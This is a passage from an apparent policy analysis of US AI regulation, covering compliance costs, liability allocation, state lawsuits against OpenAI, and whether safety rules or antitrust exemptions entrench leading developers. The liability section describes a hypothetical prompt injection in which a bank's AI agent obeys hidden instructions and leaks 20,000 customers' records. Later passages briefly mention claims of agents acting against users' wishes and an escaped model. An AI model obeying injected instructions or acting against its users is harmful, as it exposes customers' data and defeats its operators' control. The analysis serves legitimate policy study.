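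On the labour side, the Economic Policy Institute's *How a ban on enforcing state AI regulation harms worker power* similarly warned in June 2025 that the moratorium would make it easier for employers to discriminate using AI. A cost-benefit analysis of preemption has to count such losses as well as the savings.

A federal floor would preserve state protections but would not give businesses uniform rules, so Congress has to choose how much of each it wants. It could reduce the conflict by requiring states to accept equivalent paperwork, as Colorado already does for federal credit notices and SB 53 allows for incident reports. If all 20 states in the example accepted one thorough assessment, the company would pay about $120,000, and each state could still decide what happens when a tool fails.

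Uniformity matters much less for current frontier laws, because a developer can meet both California's and New York's incident-reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. It would matter more if several states gained the power to block a model. A developer can't easily keep a general-purpose model out of one state while releasing it in the other 49, so one state's decision could affect customers everywhere. The economic case for federal control is therefore much stronger for the power to block models than for disclosure rules.

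### What would settle the argument

Colorado's law will begin to produce better evidence in January 2027. Researchers could record what companies there spend on compliance, by company size and number of AI tools, and compare their use of AI with that of similar companies in states without such a law. They would need invoices and records of hours worked, because companies' worries about compliance are a poor measure of what it costs. If compliance raised production costs by close to 1 per cent, the Chamber's warnings would look much more reasonable.

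The same study should count how many applicants ask for a human review and how often the reviewer reverses the decision. If almost nobody wins a reversal, the law may be doing little good, or companies may have fixed their tools beforehand. Audits of the tools before and after January could help show which explanation is right.

To measure the cost of differences between states, researchers would need to know how much companies that already comply with several state laws spent on the second and third. For frontier laws, developers could publish how much SB 53 added to what they already spent on safety programmes. The Chamber could also release the calculation behind its figure of a quarter of a million jobs.

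## Liability and who pays when AI causes harm

A company can estimate what it will spend on notices and audits, but not what a jury might award against it. One lost lawsuit can cost more than decades of compliance, so companies may care more about who can sue them over a mistake than about the paperwork in an AI law. Liability explains a good deal of the disagreement among frontier developers and much of what adopters fear about use rules, but not why business associations opposed SB 53, which created no new duty of care.

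### How the law makes a company pay

Penalties go to the government rather than to the people a company has harmed. Legislators can cap them, as California did at $1 million per violation in SB 53, and an attorney general with a small staff will bring few cases.

To win a negligence suit, an injured person must show that a company owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. This is hard with AI because people disagree about what counts as reasonable care and the developer holds most of the records. Published safety frameworks could help by giving courts something to compare a developer's conduct with.

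Product liability focuses on whether the product was defective. If a product left the factory with a fault, the injured person usually doesn't have to prove carelessness. If the design was bad, many courts ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, which is close to a negligence test. American courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

Neither route usually covers a purely financial loss, such as the extra interest someone pays after a bank wrongly refuses them a loan. Legislators can cover such losses by creating a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a breach of a particular statute. They can also set a fixed amount of damages for each violation, so that the person suing doesn't have to prove a loss.

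Illinois's law on fingerprints and other biometric data shows why adopters fear this combination. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had employees scan their fingerprints to use its computers without first getting the written consent the law required. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation. The company estimated that damages for up to 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion, although a consent form would have cost it almost nothing. The legislature later limited each worker to one payment, which would total $9.5 million at $1,000 each, the usual amount for a careless violation.

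Companies then use contracts to divide a loss among themselves. One company may promise to cover another's losses from certain claims (an indemnity), or it may cap what the other can recover.

### One data leak under three rules

Suppose a criminal sends the Denver bank's AI agent a message containing hidden instructions. The agent obeys and sends out the records of 20,000 customers, and customers lose $4 million. Every company in the chain could have prevented this. The frontier developer trained a model that follows instructions in messages too readily, the software vendor left out a check on outgoing mail, and the bank gave the agent access to every account.

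Suppose a bank pays a vendor $300,000 a year, the vendor pays $40,000 of that to the developer for the AI model, and each contract caps liability at one year's fees. If the adopter is liable for harm, customers sue the bank. The bank can recover at most $300,000 from the vendor, which can recover at most $40,000 from the developer.

Caps like these are realistic. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limited liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Both companies and Google's cloud business also promised to defend paying customers against claims that their AI services infringed copyright. This protection was useful to a publisher but did not cover a leak or a wrongly refused loan. OpenAI's usage rules prohibited automating important credit decisions without human review, so a bank that let the agent refuse loans by itself would have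 broken them. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a small bank usually can't.

If the developer is liable instead, it pays the whole $4 million. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion, but 8 per cent for one with $50 million. The bank would also have less reason to restrict what its agent can access, and the developer can't control that access. The developer could require the bank by contract to reimburse it, unless the law prohibits such terms. Colorado's law on automated decisions restricts such terms in discrimination cases.

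A court could also divide the loss by fault. If it blamed the bank for half, the developer for 30 per cent and the vendor for 20 per cent, the companies would pay the amounts in the last row.

| Who answers | Bank pays | Software vendor pays | Frontier developer pays | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adopter, with capped contracts | $3.7 million | $260,000 | $40,000 | The developer |
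| The developer, with no right to pass on the cost | Nothing | Nothing | $4 million | The bank |
| All three, by share of fault | $2 million | $800,000 | $1.2 million | Customers, if every company can pay |

Sharing the loss is the best of the three rules for this leak because it gives each company a reason to fix the part it controls. But it is the most expensive to litigate, and a ten-person vendor may not have $800,000. Some states let victims collect an insolvent company's share from the others. A frontier developer has particular reason to dislike this collection rule because the developer will often be the richest company in the case.

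These rules matter much less if the agent misreads an applicant's income and the applicant borrows elsewhere, paying $3,000 more in interest. If the mistake involved no discrimination, the applicant may have nobody to sue, and few lawyers would take a $3,000 case anyway. Colorado's notices, corrections and human reviews would probably help that applicant more than any change in liability, and the same can be true for other small financial harms.

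### Why associations can agree to oppose lawsuits

Banks and AI developers each benefit when the other is liable for harm caused by AI. An association that represents both will struggle to say who should pay, but nearly all its members would like fewer lawsuits.

In the U.S. Chamber's comments on the New York City bills, Tomkowitz opposed letting individuals sue and paying bounties to whistleblowers because he thought both might encourage speculative litigation without necessarily making AI safer. He also argued that combining these measures with civil and possibly criminal penalties would create "substantial litigation risk and uncertainty". He wanted clear standards and predictable enforcement instead. The complaint about overlap is reasonable, since one leak could bring a city fine, a state case and a class action. But without private lawsuits, victims depend on officials who may lack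 the time or will to act.

Hospital groups, whose members mostly buy AI rather than build it, have found it easier to say that developers should pay for faults in their products. The Chamber hasn't gone that far. Its usual argument that existing law already covers most harms conflicts with its dislike of litigation, because much of that law relies on lawsuits.

### Immunity in Illinois

Frontier developers disagree more sharply about liability than about disclosure. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that they backed rival bills in Illinois in April 2026. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. This would have included cases in which a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear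 weapon. A developer would have had to publish a safety plan, and would have lost the protection only if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that was careless but not reckless would have paid nothing under the bill. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". PPC Land quoted AI lawyer Elena Gurevich as saying the bill would reduce liability to "compliance rituals". OpenAI replied that the bill reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

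A better argument for some limit on liability is that a developer cannot foresee everything a criminal will do with its model, and an award large enough to bankrupt it might not compensate most victims. But SB 3444 also covered disasters that the AI itself caused, so it would have removed liability for the harms that a developer's safety testing is meant to prevent.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which its head of state government relations called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. That liability would probably have cost Anthropic less than OpenAI, because Anthropic's consumer chatbot is for adults only. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is stronger evidence of sincerity than its support for SB 3261, because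 SB 3444 would have protected Anthropic too.

Illinois went on to enact SB 315, the law with independent verification that OpenAI later praised. By 2 June OpenAI had changed its language on liability. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the full text of OpenAI's federal blueprint, says that liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and should not provide "blanket safe harbors". OpenAI could argue that this still allows a narrower safe harbor like the one in SB 3444, which protected only developers that met its conditions.

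Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security + Technology commentary on the blueprint, similarly criticized OpenAI for not saying what standard of care would apply, who could sue, or whether complying with the federal rules would protect a developer or only count as evidence that it had been careful. Khan also objected that OpenAI's wording bases liability on how severe the harm was, when liability usually depends on how the company behaved. Serious harms below the required severity could go without a remedy.

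Whether complying with federal rules protects a company from lawsuits depends on the statute. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a heart catheter barred an injured patient from suing over its design under state law. A year later it allowed a patient to sue a drugmaker over a warning label that federal regulators had approved. The medical device statute expressly overrode state requirements, while the drug statute had no such clause. A federal AI law could similarly bar lawsuits through a single clause that few people outside the industry notice.

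Anthropic says in its June framework that compliance should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or even a presumption that it is not liable, and that federal law should not interfere with state lawsuits. A court could still treat compliance as evidence of care. This is the clearest position any frontier developer has taken, and it would leave Anthropic more exposed to liability than the Illinois bill would have.

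Google does not appear to have taken a public position on either Illinois bill, but it told the White House in March 2025 that developers often have little visibility or control over how others use their models and should not be responsible when others misuse them.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that private bodies under government supervision certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over misuse by their customers, which would give developers a strong reason to accept inspections without a law requiring them. The arrangement works only if certification demands real safety work, because certified developers would no longer have to fear those lawsuits if they did too little.

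### The Senate's duty of care

The duty of care discussed in the Senate talks of September 2026 was unusual because, according to press reports, officials would have enforced it. In ordinary negligence law, a company owes this duty to people it might injure, and they enforce it by suing.

*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a proposal that would have required companies to design their most capable models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could have asked for proof of reasonable precautions and sent government auditors to test a company's products. A developer could have gone to federal court to challenge an order blocking a release. Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that it was still unclear what would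 count as "reasonable". That word would have determined how strict the law was, as it does in negligence cases, but a jury would not have been the first to interpret it.

The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design a biological weapon. If those laws included state negligence law, federal supervision might have replaced the right of an attack's victims to sue.

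OpenAI supported a deal, even though its June blueprint had said that government testers should recommend changes and not "approve or block deployments". Under the blueprint, a developer could have released a model without penalty if the testers missed their deadline. OpenAI may have changed its mind over the summer. Anthropic objected to a standing power for the Commerce Department. The main business associations do not seem to have commented publicly on the duty of care. President Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate, so the bill might not have become law even with their support.

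Congress has since moved further towards lawsuits as a remedy for AI harm. In October, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. At the start of December, three House members, including one Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This would help, for example, a hospital whose network was damaged by an escaped model. Neither the SAFE draft nor the two rival frontier bills would preempt stronger state laws.

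Republicans have proposed new liability as well. In March, Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) described Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, which would impose a duty of care on developers and adopters and bring AI closer to product liability. Business associations have more reason to worry about that draft than about the SAFE draft, because it would apply to adopters such as the Denver bank.

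### The states' suits against OpenAI

States have sued AI companies without waiting for new statutes. Early in 2026, Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* explained that the state was treating ChatGPT as a defective product.

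On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they coordinated and used the same lawyers but filed in their own courts. Their main allegation is that OpenAI told parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. The states say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. The courts have not yet decided whether these allegations are true.

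Most of these claims concern a consumer product, but the states also cited the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face to argue that OpenAI's agents can act against their users' wishes. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A state court in Des Moines therefore already had a case involving a frontier risk that the Senate had failed to legislate on.

State lawsuits over harm from ChatGPT could cost OpenAI far more than any penalty in a state frontier law. In August Meta agreed to settle similar claims about children's safety on social media for $18 billion (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), which is 18,000 times the maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation. OpenAI may never have to pay that much, since 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and OpenAI's products are newer. But it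 also faces dozens of private suits, and in June it received a subpoena from several states, Fortune (2026) reported. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors will want to know how much these cases might cost.

OpenAI said it had built strong protections for young users and wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A defendant would be expected to say this, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer regulation. A lawsuit can cost one developer billions and its rivals nothing, whereas a rule imposes similar costs on all of them.

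The suits also show that existing law can be a serious threat to developers, which supports Mark Zuckerberg's statement that AI companies already face significant liability. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so a federal law that blocked such suits would take power from officials in the party that has led the campaign for preemption. OpenAI's June blueprint would leave the protection of young people to the states.

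### Lawsuits compared with paperwork

Meta's settlement would pay for the hypothetical $20 million safety programme for 900 years. A developer is therefore likely to worry more about lawsuits than about paperwork, and OpenAI's record in Illinois supports this. In April it backed a liability shield to limit what it might owe after a disaster. In July it praised a law requiring independent verification, so it was willing to accept inspections that California had dropped as too demanding.

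Developers objected less to SB 53 than to SB 1047, which is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Wiener dropped other provisions besides liability, and developers may have accepted disclosure because it was cheap rather than because they were relieved about lawsuits.

Disclosure can also expose a developer to liability. The states' complaints rely partly on OpenAI's own statements, including an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research and its admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Future plaintiffs can check a developer's conduct against every safety framework it publishes, so a developer that accepts transparency takes on some extra legal risk unless it also obtains a safe harbor.

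The White Castle case is better evidence than any survey of why businesses that use AI worry about liability. Their lobbyists accept some notice and record-keeping requirements much more readily than private lawsuits. Colorado's replacement law reflects that preference by leaving enforcement of its new duties to the attorney general.

Liability explains the difference between Anthropic and the Chamber less well. Anthropic accepts more paperwork and full exposure to lawsuits, while several associations opposed SB 53 even though it added little paperwork or legal exposure for most of their members. On lawsuits, OpenAI's support for the Illinois shield put it closer to the Chamber than to Anthropic. Its June statement against blanket safe harbors moved it part of the way back, and the SAFE AI Act's liability clause would require OpenAI to be much more specific.

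## Whether safety rules protect the largest developers from competition

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for rules that would cost them money, but this doesn't prove good faith, because a company can profit from an expensive rule that costs its rivals more. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, raised this suspicion three days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

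The suspicion that safety rules protect the largest developers from competition is weakly supported for the frontier laws that developers have backed so far, because those laws exempt most potential rivals. It is better supported for an antitrust exemption that would let the leading companies agree to slow down.

### Where the theory comes from

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He thought an industry with enough political power would use the state to keep out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business from 1938. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, uses the same example and notes that the board approved no new major national airlines in 40 years. Stigler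 also found that in the 1930s, states tended to set stricter limits on truck weight where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced the most competition from trucks.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might welcome a cost increase that is larger for its rivals. Suppose a large developer and several smaller ones sell similar AI services for $10 a unit. A new rule adds 10 cents to the large developer's cost per unit and $1 to each smaller developer's. If the smaller developers then raise their prices by 60 cents, the large developer can do the same and earn 50 cents more on each unit. Its total profit rises unless the higher price drives away too many customers.

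This example depends on a cost that rises with sales. Most of the cost of a frontier law is fixed, so it gives developers no new reason to raise their prices. Such a law would protect the largest developers mainly if it caused smaller companies to leave the market or never enter it.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors were shut. Neither group had to lie for the alliance to work, and a single company can have both motives. Amodei could sincerely worry about catastrophe and still propose rules that protect Anthropic from competition.

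The details of a proposal are better evidence of its supporters' motives than its stated purpose is. A bootlegger and a Baptist would both support closing liquor stores on Sundays, but only the Baptist would also want extra police to catch bootleggers.

### Four predictions

If the leading developers were mainly seeking protection from competition, they would want rules that impose large fixed costs on every developer and require a licence to build or sell a model. They would also want low coverage thresholds, so that small rivals had to comply, and would oppose rules that bind only the largest companies.

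Frontier developers support rules that impose fixed costs. Besides reports and outside evaluators, Anthropic proposes requiring regular penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems, and a security programme that covers a developer's whole AI development environment. But only companies above the thresholds it proposes would have to pay for these measures.

Fixed costs do not seem to explain which developers support regulation, because those with the most revenue have not been the most supportive. In 2024 and 2025, Google and Meta had many times Anthropic's revenue and could have absorbed the costs far more easily. Both opposed SB 1047, and neither registered support for SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed.

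The evidence on licensing is mixed. Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability, which is close to what Stigler would have predicted. OpenAI dropped the idea in its June 2026 blueprint, under which government testers would not approve or block releases. But Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported that Altman also wanted an American-led international forum to certify companies, using market access as leverage. Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Either scheme could work like a licence. Anthropic suggests licences only for evaluators, though its plan would let an agency stop a developer from releasing further models.

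The prediction about low thresholds fits the evidence less well. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, Anthropic suggested in July 2025 covering developers with roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending. Eleven months later, it kept the spending figure but raised the revenue figure to $500 million, which would exempt more of its competitors. Its computing threshold is lower than California's, but the financial tests would exempt most start-ups.

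The leading advocates of regulation have not opposed rules aimed at the largest companies. Anthropic wants requirements to apply only to established frontier developers, so that they do not burden start-ups. OpenAI wants them to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, by contrast, complained that SB 53 singled out large companies.

Stigler observed that small companies often win concessions when an industry seeks regulation, because legislators care about them. An exemption for start-ups might therefore fit his theory, as a concession needed to pass a law. But a theory that fits both low and high thresholds explains little about this case. It is more useful when applied to the companies that are not exempt.

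### What the thresholds do to a rival

The table applies three sets of thresholds to five invented companies. Each has trained a model using twice California's computation threshold and has kept its yearly AI spending constant for three years.

| Company | SB 53 | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: $40 million revenue, $300 million yearly AI spending | Basic report and incident reports | No duties | Model report and incident reports |
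| Well-funded laboratory: $20 million revenue, $2 billion spending | Basic report and incident reports | All duties | Model report and incident reports |
| Fast-growing rival: $600 million revenue, $800 million spending | All duties | All duties | Also a safety framework and yearly audit |
| Industrial company new to AI: $30 billion revenue, $100 million of it from AI, $300 million spending | All duties | No duties | Model report and incident reports |
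| Leader: $20 billion revenue, $15 billion spending | All duties | All duties | Also continual outside assessment |

The start-up has light duties or none under all three, which is the main reply to the charge of regulatory capture. Such a law gives a new company a small cost advantage over the leaders until it becomes large.

Critics answer that a successful start-up does not stay small. Suppose that crossing the $500 million revenue threshold costs a company $20 million a year, and that it keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of revenue. It would need another $100 million in revenue to recover the cost, so it would make more profit just below the threshold than anywhere between $500 million and $600 million.

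Companies do sometimes stay small to avoid regulation. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in a 2016 study that unusually many French firms stopped just short of 50 employees, the size at which many labour regulations began to apply. But most French firms are a poor comparison for a frontier developer. A developer that doubles its revenue each year would grow from $500 million to $600 million in about three months. SB 53 also uses the previous year's revenue, which gives a growing company some time to prepare. Few investors would refuse to fund such a company because of the paperwork.

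A power to block releases is a more serious obstacle. The leader in the table could probably survive a six-month delay to one model because it has others to sell. The fast-growing rival might depend on a single model that is about to overtake the leader's. Anthropic's framework lists a possible safeguard, under which the agency would have to hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards and developers could challenge its remedies quickly in court. A delay under equal standards would still hurt the rival more, because it has fewer other products to sell.

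Only Anthropic's plan would impose full duties on the well-funded laboratory. A leading developer might fear such a challenger, but the laboratory could also build a dangerous model, and it has few customers to complain if something goes wrong. Safety and self-interest both favour covering it, so the spending test does little to distinguish the two motives.

### How the leaders could still benefit

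Open-weight models compete with the leading developers' models on price, and some safety rules would be hard for open-weight developers to meet. Anthropic's proposed duties contain no exception for open weights. Because users can remove an open model's safeguards, its developer could fail an evaluation that a company selling online access to an equally capable model would pass. Safety might justify that result, but the leading developers would also lose a cheap competitor.

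Distillation raises a similar problem. Anthropic wants channels for large developers to tell the government and one another about attempts to copy their models this way. The proposal has a safety reason, since copies may lack the original's safeguards. But distillation is also one of the cheapest ways for a smaller company to catch up, and the leaders would be sharing information about who was doing it.

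The largest developers are also likely to influence the standards, whatever thresholds the law sets. Under Anthropic's plan, an agency would review each year which developers are covered, with input from industry, academia, governments and civil society. The companies that build frontier models have the most to say about testing them. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have lawyers, security teams and government contacts, while start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb." Industry groups can also be narrow. Just Security points out that the Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups or smaller companies among its members. Cohere's complaint that dominant companies want to write everyone's rules is most persuasive on the question of who shapes the standards.

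Representatives of small companies have made this argument about AI regulation more generally. *Antitrust at a Crossroads* (2025), from the app developers' trade association ACT, warned that some measures would be effectively impossible for anyone but the world's largest companies to comply with, and would build "competitive moats" around those companies. That warning applies much better to a rule with no size threshold than to SB 53.

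### Evidence from European privacy law

Researchers have not had time to measure how frontier AI laws affect competition. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and there are too few frontier developers for reliable statistics. The best comparison is probably the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They recorded which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring visits. A week after the law took effect, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for EU residents. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, which raised concentration among suppliers by 17 per cent. Most of the increase came from suppliers that used personal data,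 and Google and Facebook gained share relative to other suppliers.

The overall increase had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. Another study by Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites and found that Google lost less business than other suppliers and increased its share in important markets. These findings are good reasons to take the worry seriously, but the GDPR applies to companies of every size, so the studies don't show what happens when small companies are exempt.

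They do suggest that a law could hurt even the companies it exempts. Websites may have dropped small suppliers partly because a well-known name seemed safer. The Denver bank could likewise prefer an AI developer with an independent evaluator's report to one that the law never required to hire an evaluator. A start-up could then feel pressure to buy an evaluation it doesn't legally need. That pressure would be a benefit of the law if the start-up's model really is riskier, but for a small, harmless model it would be a drawback that adds to market concentration.

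### An agreement to slow down

An agreement to develop AI more slowly restricts competition directly, because improving models is one of the main ways that developers compete, while laws that require safety tests restrict it only as a side effect. Safety and self-interest are therefore hardest to separate when developers agree to slow down.

The leading companies could gain a lot from such an agreement. Limiting the rate of progress and capping capability both slow the most dangerous development, but only a limit on the rate keeps the developers in the same order. If one developer is six months ahead of another and both halve their rate of progress, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower now needs a year to cover it. If both instead agree not to go beyond a level of capability that the leader has already reached, the follower catches up in six months and the lead disappears.

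Amodei proposed limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress, and wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this partly as reassurance that safety work need not ruin a company, but a rival could reasonably read it as a promise to keep Anthropic in front. As Karpf noted, the company was winning the race and had just had two consecutive profitable quarters. However, if the limit applied only to "unchecked" progress, meaning progress that nobody had verified as safe, a trailing developer that passed the checks could move faster than a leader that failed them.

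Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US federal antitrust statute, already prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning no justification can make them lawful. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, and that a court might treat a joint pause by AI labs the same way.

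Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a defence. An association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act.

The legal risk of a pause depends on how developers carry it out. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until the problem is fixed. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because Section 1 requires an agreement, and high if they all sign a contract. Separate contracts with the same auditor are easier to defend than a joint contract, but they still let one company's failed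 test hold back another's product. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

Companies have some reason to fear antitrust suits. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, possibly harming paying subscribers. Public endorsements of an essay are fairly weak evidence of an agreement. But successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials decide not to.

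### The proposed exemption

Congress was considering an exemption before Amodei's essay appeared. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) described it as a "narrowly tailored" safe harbor for sharing threat information and coordinating defensive measures, mainly against China.

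The text would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI if their only purpose was to reduce listed security risks. These include weapons, loss of human control and AI that improves itself in dangerous ways. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department's antitrust chief in writing beforehand, but they would not need approval.

Under the bill's safeguards, companies claiming the exemption would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and that any other purposes were an insubstantial part of the agreement. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall.

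The bill also has gaps that could help a company seeking protection from competition. The clause that rules out price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts refers only to the part of the bill on sharing information, so only the "exclusive purpose" test would limit companies that agreed to slow down. The government would have to keep the companies' notices secret, so a smaller rival might never learn of an agreement. The bill sets no time limit on an agreement and does not require the companies to let others join.

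Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. By autumn the idea had prominent opponents. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request a ruse.

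A law requiring every frontier developer to slow down would avoid most of this trouble and leave the decision to legislators instead of the companies. Amodei has asked for both a pacing law and help with coordination, so his position is consistent with either motive. A company that wanted the exemption but opposed the law would look much more like it was seeking protection from competition.

### What antitrust experts told the Chamber

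In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree, for safety reasons, to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It offered two answers. One was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles can already tell genuine safety cooperation from an ordinary restriction on competition. The other was that companies need an exemption or guidance, because such agreements carry obvious legal risk whatever their motive.

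Most respondents opposed an exemption but thought that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested formal letters in which the Justice Department or the FTC tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One recalled a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting safety excuse lost competition at all, since other social goals could then excuse it too. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. One respondent who rejected an exemption wanted the government to regulate AI in advance instead, which is quite different from the Chamber's view.

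The survey is useful for its arguments but weak as a measure of expert opinion. The Chamber picked the experts, quoted them without attaching names to their answers, and described their views with words such as "several" rather than numbers. The survey's second option also combined an exemption with guidance, although most respondents wanted only guidance. Antitrust experts also have no special knowledge of how likely an AI catastrophe is, and that likelihood largely determines how much lost competition would be worth accepting.

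Guidance is a sensible place to start, partly because so little exists. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry about replacing them in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum. Just Security warns that official letters often take months, which is too slow during an emergency. That delay matters much less for a standing agreement on how to test models. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

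### How to tell capture from safety

A developer's motives are hard to observe, but one that wants protection from competition should lose interest in a bill that no longer provides it, while one that wants safety should continue to support the bill. Wiener raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 before it passed, which relieved smaller competitors of most duties, and Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway. This is modest evidence against regulatory capture, since the duties were light enough that Anthropic had little to gain from imposing them on anyone.

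A regulator's record would be more informative. If an agency gains the power to block models, researchers should compare how it treats leaders and challengers whose models performed similarly in safety tests. If challengers wait longer for evaluations or face more suspensions, the rules are protecting the leaders, even if unintentionally. If the agency is equally strict with both, and leaders sometimes lose months of sales, regulatory capture becomes a poor explanation. A similar comparison would have clearly shown that the Civil Aeronautics Board protected established airlines.

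Congress could also test the companies before giving them an antitrust exemption. It could require that any agreement expire after a few months, be public, be open to smaller developers, and cap capability at a fixed level so that competitors could catch up. These conditions would remove most of the commercial benefit to the leading developers, but some would reduce safety, because more companies would reach the most dangerous level. A leading developer that still wanted the exemption on those terms would have a strong answer to Ferguson.

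## Whether lobbying and campaign spending match public positions

Lobbyists and election campaigns cost millions, while publishing an essay in favour of regulation costs a company almost nothing, so a company's spending is better evidence of what it wants. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Anthropic mostly spend in line with their public positions. OpenAI is harder to judge, because its president paid for a campaign against state AI laws and the company later asked states for more of them.

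### What the lobbying totals show

Organisations that lobby the federal government must report their spending every three months. Legis1, a service that analyses these reports, ranked the U.S. Chamber first in 2025, with $71.2 million. Meta came fifth, ahead of every other technology company.

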